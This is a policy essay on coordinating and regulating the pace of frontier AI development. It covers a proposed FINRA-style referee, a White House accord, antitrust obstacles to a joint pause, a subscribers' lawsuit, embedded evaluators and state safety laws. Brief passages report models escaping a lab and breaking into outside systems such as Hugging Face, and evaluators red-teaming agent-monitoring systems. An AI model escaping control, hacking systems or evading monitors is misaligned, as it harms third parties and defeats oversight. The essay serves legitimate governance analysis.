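In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, Hassabis proposed an organisation that could apply common rules. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) describes a US-led body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. The companies would pay for it, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

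The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It can do this because the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, which keeps firms from leaving when a rule becomes expensive, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

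On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that FINRA was the model. Companies can set up the office, tests and staff themselves, but only Congress can make membership compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July that such a regulator's success would depend on its design. The design choices that matter for slowing down are whether the body can block a release, whether its power covers models that a company uses only internally, and who appoints the people who decide.

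### The White House Accord

The agreement with the most signatures so far is much weaker than any of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

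Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models don't break into other systems.
- A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
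- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord creates no new legal duties, but it leaves open making these measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

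The accord sets no limit on capabilities or speed, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as before. The outside auditor could detect bad controls but has no stated power to stop anything, and a company that ignored the accord would suffer only embarrassment. Still, Zuckerberg, who had objected to giving a few institutions control over the pace of AI, accepted outside audits under the accord alongside the people he disagreed with. If those audits become routine, a later agreement on pace could build on them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

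### Hotlines and compacts between governments

A hotline for AI incidents between the United States and China is a more modest idea than any of Amodei's global agreements, because it limits nothing. Its purpose is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, American officials could explain what had happened and help shut the model down before Beijing retaliated. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline would not reveal whether the other side is secretly racing, but people who have dealt with each other during small accidents may find it easier to negotiate about larger matters.

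Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place to discuss the race than a meeting of democracies. But it works by consensus, so any compact is likely to be vague. None of the four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development, though such a limit would need disclosure and independent checks.

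### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to slow down is an agreement of that kind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering their justifications.

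Agreements to limit output usually belong to the per se group. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, the price goes up just as if they had agreed to raise it. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because it is an agreement among AI companies to stop developing and releasing products.

The companies would answer that their purpose was safety, but that might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good and the engineers couldn't ask judges to decide otherwise for their profession.

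AI companies have some better arguments. The risks they worry about are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't their customers, so a court might be more lenient toward a pause that was tied to a failed test and monitored by outsiders. The Supreme Court has also made allowances for unusual industries. In 1984 it declined to apply the per se rule to a college sports association's limits on televised football, because a league can't exist unless rivals agree on some things. But the association still lost, so even after years of expensive litigation, the companies would be relying on a case that the defendant lost.

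The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. The table compares several arrangements, using Felstead's assessments of the legal risk.

| Arrangement | Would it restrain a developer that wants to race? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Hardly | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Fairly well | Moderate, because one firm's failed test still stops another firm's product |
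| Developers sign a pause agreement with one another | Well, if they can detect breaches | High |
| A law requires developers to pause | Well, if the government enforces it | Very low |

In the first three rows, the agreements that work better also carry more legal risk. Commitment, notification, inspection and penalties make a pause hold, but a prosecutor would use each of them to prove that the companies had an agreement and what it contained. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it has the same problem. Stopping alone would be legal, but Felstead points out that the rival would have to consent to the help, and the two would then have an agreement.

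### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for an injunction and treble damages, three times the loss they can prove. Levine (2026) sets out the claim in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

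The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public. Price-fixing cases usually depend on secret meetings and leaked emails, but the plaintiffs have none. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They add that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

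The plaintiffs also use the companies' statements about a legal waiver against them. In his essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

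The plaintiffs' subscription prices haven't gone up, so they claim a different kind of loss. They argue that a subscription buys access to the best models and to a stream of improvements, and that if the improvements slow down, the same monthly fee buys less. Suppose a $20 subscription would be worth $22 to a customer if the companies competed fully, but is worth only $20 because they don't. The loss is $2 a month, which the court would triple to $6. Across tens of millions of subscribers, that would be a large sum even for these companies. But no one knows how good the models would otherwise have been, and the plaintiffs concede that the alleged slowdown had not yet shown up in any product.

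The plaintiffs don't claim that the fears about safety are fake. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

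The case looks weak on the public evidence. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, which is different from agreeing with Amodei to do it. Nobody named a limit, a starting date or a penalty, so the September statements are poor evidence of a cartel, just as they were a poor safety measure. The joint work that OpenAI confirmed was on a standards body, and rivals in many industries lawfully write standards together. Google and Anthropic also released record or near-record models in the following two months. The plaintiffs' best hope is the working group, because if the case proceeds, the court could make the companies hand over its members' messages to one another.

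By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. The responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. The judge had not certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone else in it.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers have to consider the cost of years in court, copycat suits, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves of the companies' conduct. The White House Accord doesn't remove this risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The six companies can meet to discuss standards, as they promised Trump, but if they used those meetings to agree on release dates, his signature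 would probably not protect them.

### Ways to make coordination legal

The simplest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law. The agencies used to publish guidelines on how rivals could work together, but withdrew them in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead would like the agencies to say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

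Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would suit a detailed proposal, such as the shared auditor, better than a general wish to slow down. Requesting one takes more work than reading a guideline, and the companies would have to reveal their plan to the agency that might sue them.

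Neither remedy would have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit, because the agencies can promise only what they will do. Protection from private plaintiffs has to come from Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would cover joint safety testing but not a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they are open, temporary and subject to review. Congress could also pass a law modeled on a 2015 act that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. This would let developers warn one another about a dangerous capability, but not agree on how to respond.

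Congress could instead order developers to stop when their models pass a dangerous threshold. This would mostly remove the legal problem, since companies that obey the law aren't conspiring, and the problem of firms that refuse to join. The government has already delayed individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. But a general duty to pause would require legislators to agree on the thresholds, and Felstead saw no sign that such a duty was coming.

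An exemption also faces political obstacles. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who is often hostile to technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Altman was therefore sensible not to wait if the work he had in mind was testing and inspection. If he meant limits on how fast OpenAI and its rivals improve their models, Amodei's caution was legally sounder.

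### Can the companies police themselves?

Hawley's worry is fair. A meeting about safety limits gives rivals a chance to discuss release dates, and an expensive testing rule can keep small competitors out. An exemption could reduce the danger if it covered only safety tests and training limits, excluded prices and customers, expired after a year or two, and required the companies to publish what they agreed. Some danger would remain, because a limit on training affects what the companies sell and when.

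Karpf's objection is more basic. He believes that Amodei means what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions first, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they conflict with those ambitions. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for his evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that requirement and the threat of fines, he expects something closer to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns the same will depend on the company's backers for the money.

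The accord is open to this criticism because it has no rule on who chooses or pays the outside auditor. On the day the companies signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the people whose warnings were dismissed were already doing part of what the accord's second layer requires.

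Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, so he and Karpf disagree less about the goal than about whether to trust a company in the meantime. Evaluators without legal power have also found things that companies would rather not advertise. METR, for example, published a higher estimate of Anthropic's speed-up than the company had. Such findings are useful while Congress does nothing, and they are evidence that voluntary inspection can inform the public. They don't settle Karpf's doubt about whether it can make a company stop, because no evaluator has yet had to try.

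### Companies and countries that stay outside

Every signatory of the accord is American. DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't sign, and neither did smaller American developers such as Thinking Machines. An agreement among the leaders can work without other developers as long as they are far enough behind. If the American leaders had slowed to half speed when Kimi K3 came out in July and Moonshot had kept its pace, Moonshot would have caught up in about nine months.

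The leaders could agree that the limit lapses when an outsider comes within, say, two months of reaching it. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give any signatory that wanted to race a reason to exaggerate how close the outsider was. Export controls could instead slow outsiders down, but they make Beijing less willing to join later.

The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow for a danger that affects everyone. It wants a body with wider legitimacy to work with the United Nations, certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Inspections would be designed for countries that don't trust one another. This approach would leave fewer countries outside the agreement, but it would take the longest to set up, and Amodei fears that AI agents could do enormous damage within a year. It makes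 more sense to start with the few companies that could cause the damage soonest, under rules that let others join, than to wait for a treaty with everyone.

### Why not slow down alone?

Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. His suggestion has a legal advantage, because a company that slows down by itself has made no agreement that anyone, including the subscribers in *Buist*, could sue over.

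A developer that is careful alone may lose customers while its computing bills stay the same, but that doesn't excuse doing nothing. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August without a promise from anyone else to do the same, and it stayed near the front. A company with a lead of a few months can make short delays, monitor more strictly and limit releases without falling behind, but a year's pause would leave the less careful companies in front.

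As a middle course between acting alone and signing a contract, a developer could announce a limit for itself, let outsiders confirm that it is keeping to it, and say that it will drop the limit if a rival exceeds it. Rivals would be free to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this can work if each company can see what the others are doing. It is legally riskier than it looks, because a public promise that depends on what competitors do resembles an invitation to them, and the subscribers' lawyers have already described Amodei's essay as an offer. A company that wanted to be safe in court would have to leave out the condition, but the condition is what gives its rivals a reason to hold back.

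## Safety measures that do not depend on rivals agreeing

Developers that cannot agree to slow down together can still commit to specific safety measures, and lawmakers can require the same measures of every developer under their jurisdiction. Both approaches work better if the measures are in place before a rival gets close.

### Why it helps to decide early

A developer that waits until a rival is close behind to decide how much testing to do will make that decision when it has the most to lose from being cautious. Its staff will also know this while they interpret unclear test results. If the company has already written down which results mean a delay, the staff only have to decide whether those results occurred. Scientists register predictions before an experiment for a similar reason. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their prediction about risk, so they couldn't quietly reinterpret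 their results when it failed.

Some measures also take a long time to set up. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, about as long as the lowest estimate of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November. A developer that started looking for evaluators only after a worrying test result could use up its lead before they finished. Laws take even longer, and Amodei describes legislators as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

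### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers often see a model only briefly, just before its release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to employees.

Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit such evaluators. Six days later the company announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update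 on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has had early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's models broke into that summer.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove details in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides which details belong in them. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. Readers of METR's November assessment therefore knew that most of the best evidence was missing.

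Outside evaluators given access have already found faults that a company can fix without waiting for its rivals. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

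Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

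METR is more financially independent than some other evaluators, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, although it said when announcing the partnership that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). But METR still needs companies to give it access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good relations with them affected how it designed the exercise.

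Evaluators also give spies another way to get laboratories' secrets, and an evaluator that knows the secrets of several laboratories is an attractive target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

A more basic difficulty is that evaluators may have little to verify. Drawing on experience of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as they can. Rivals could then copy safety methods that work, and outsiders could tell a tough evaluator from a lenient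 one.

Published evidence can also help rivals catch up, so a company will sometimes have to choose between openness and its lead. But a detailed account of how to monitor an AI agent would probably help a competitor less than an equally detailed account of how to train one.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The table sets METR's arrangement beside that of American bank examiners.

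| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they have access | The law requires it | Anthropic invited them |
| Who pays them | Public agencies, some of which charge all their banks fees | METR, which raises its own money |
| What they may publish | Very little about any one bank | Their findings, minus what Anthropic removes |
| What they can stop | Unsafe practices, by legal order | Nothing |

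METR is better placed than bank examiners to inform the public, but less able to make an institution change. Examiners' legal powers help only if they use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

The fees banks pay the agency that examines them are worth copying. A bank owes the money regardless, so it can't punish a strict examiner by refusing to pay. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

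### Waiting periods and a postponed model

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes two other measures that Anthropic had added by the end of November. Under one of them, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research aimed at making future models more capable. A rule like this works best when set in advance, because nobody has to argue about the length of the wait when an exciting new model is ready.

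The rule will matter more if progress speeds up. Suppose a developer produces a better model every ten weeks and can't start on the next one until the last is available for research. A two-week wait would stretch the cycle to 12 weeks and slow progress by a sixth. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace, and if the cycle fell to two days, it would cut the pace to an eighth. The real effect is smaller, because researchers can carry on with the old model in the meantime. But a fixed wait would still slow recursive self-improvement without anyone having to recognise when it began.

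The weak point is the definition of a new model. A developer that improved one model a little every day might never trigger the wait, or might argue that the wait didn't apply.

Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a real sacrifice, because Anthropic may have been only two months ahead of OpenAI. However, the company had an unreleased model that scored almost seven points above its best public one, so it still had a better product to sell. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as steps it hopes "to formalize over time", so for now it can also drop them.

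### What three state laws require

Stanton reports that Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone even if Anthropic and most of its rivals were careful. Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI, but three states have.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

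New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires developers to publish frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

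Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. They mostly let each developer decide how careful to be, then require it to tell the public what it decided. The fines are also tiny for these companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### How a legal minimum changes the race

In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, racing always earns a developer one point more than being careful. A government penalty for racing of more than one point would therefore make being careful the better choice, whatever the rival did. If the government caught only a quarter of the developers who raced, the penalty would have to be more than four points.

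A much smaller penalty can help in the stag hunt, where a developer holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Taking a quarter of a point off the payoffs for racing lowers that threshold to one-half. The law also gives each developer more reason to expect the other to hold back. The state laws probably help more by raising this expectation than by lowering the threshold, since developers can learn a little about what their rivals are doing from published frameworks and incident reports.

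*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a larger benefit if a law can enforce a minimum level of safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader in that model can choose a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, because the runner-up is willing to drop every precaution to overtake it. If the law requires everyone to choose at least 0.7, the runner-up can't go any lower, so the leader can use its lead for extra safety, choosing 0.9 and still winning. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 10%, whereas it would be 30% if the leader chose only the required minimum.

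The model treats safety as a single number that an inspector can measure, which no inspector can do for a real AI system. But a government can check whether a developer ran particular tests and waited for the results. The power to block the release of an AI system would also change the payoffs far more than a $1 million fine, because a developer that skipped the tests could lose everything it hoped to gain by releasing early.

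### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of federal legislation. The table combines Stanton's account of his five principles with some of the questions a bill would have to settle.

| Principle | What a bill would have to define |
|---|---|
| Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Which models and incidents count |
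| Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block dangerous ones | How much risk is unacceptable |
| Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators | Who pays them and what they may publish |
| A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors | How much more capable, and how long a wait |
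| The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | The measure and the permitted rate |

Amodei earlier proposed letting the government block only the deployment of models. He now wants it to be able to block training and internal use as well. This follows from the worry about recursive self-improvement, since a company can use a model to build better ones without selling it. The broader power would also give officials control over a company's private research, and Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

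The last principle is the least developed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief scientists disagree about what to measure, and nobody has proposed a number for the law. The fourth principle is closer to usable because a waiting period can be applied without forecasting what a model will be able to do. Legislators would still have to decide what "significantly greater capabilities" means, because otherwise a developer could keep each of ten successive models just below the threshold.

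The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and he doubted that enough Republicans would join them to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

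### Developers that the law doesn't reach

American inspectors can't enter a laboratory in Beijing, so a legal minimum in the United States could help Chinese developers catch up. How much it helps them depends on the kind of rule. If every American model has to spend an extra month in testing, a lead of 4.4 months shrinks to 3.4 and stays there, as long as developers keep working on the next model during the tests. If a rule slows American developers to 80% of their former speed, the same lead disappears in 22 months.

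So the objection is weak against the first three principles and stronger against the fifth. A waiting period falls in between, because it adds a little time to every generation of models. Amodei replies that America can have "the best of both worlds" by combining regulation with chip controls, limits on renting data centres, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. Those measures might lengthen the lead, but nobody yet knows by how much.

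### Rules that fit badly

Amodei used to argue that it was too early to write detailed rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws in the meantime. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, at least for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

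Legal thresholds can become outdated quickly. Anthropic has already led the field with models that fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in California's and New York's laws. Amodei's earlier proposal also relied on a threshold of computing power. A legislature can avoid some of this problem by putting the duty to test in the law and letting an agency update the thresholds and tests, which are harder to get right. But that gives the agency a lot of discretion, and companies would lobby it.

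Amodei's model for such an agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. Competition can weaken that kind of regulation too, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus, and that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which no voluntary evaluator could have done. AI regulators would need enough expertise of their own to avoid relying on the companies' staff, who know the models best but would also lose the most from a delay.

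### Who can afford to comply

Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Anthropic's planned $1 billion for evaluation is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, $200 million would be 40% of revenue. A small company wouldn't need to spend that much, but the costs of things like secure computers and specialist testers don't shrink in proportion to sales.

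The state laws deal with this by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties. That protects competition but can leave dangerous models exempt, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. In Polborn's model, any player can cause a catastrophe, so one reckless newcomer could do so even if everyone else were careful. It would be better to apply the testing rules to every sufficiently capable model, which most start-ups would never build, and to pay for the tests from a fund that developers contribute to in proportion to their revenue.

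### Rules that companies rewrite

A threshold set in advance is useful only if it is still in force when a model reaches it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and later changed its definition of a highly capable model, so a sceptic can reasonably conclude that companies keep their rules only until they become burdensome.

California's law only partly solves this. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can weaken the framework first if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

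Legislators could let a company tighten its safety rules at any time but apply a weaker rule only to models it hadn't yet started training. A developer could still adopt a better test, but it couldn't lower the pass mark for a finished model in response to a rival's release. Banning all revisions would be a mistake, because some old thresholds were badly designed.
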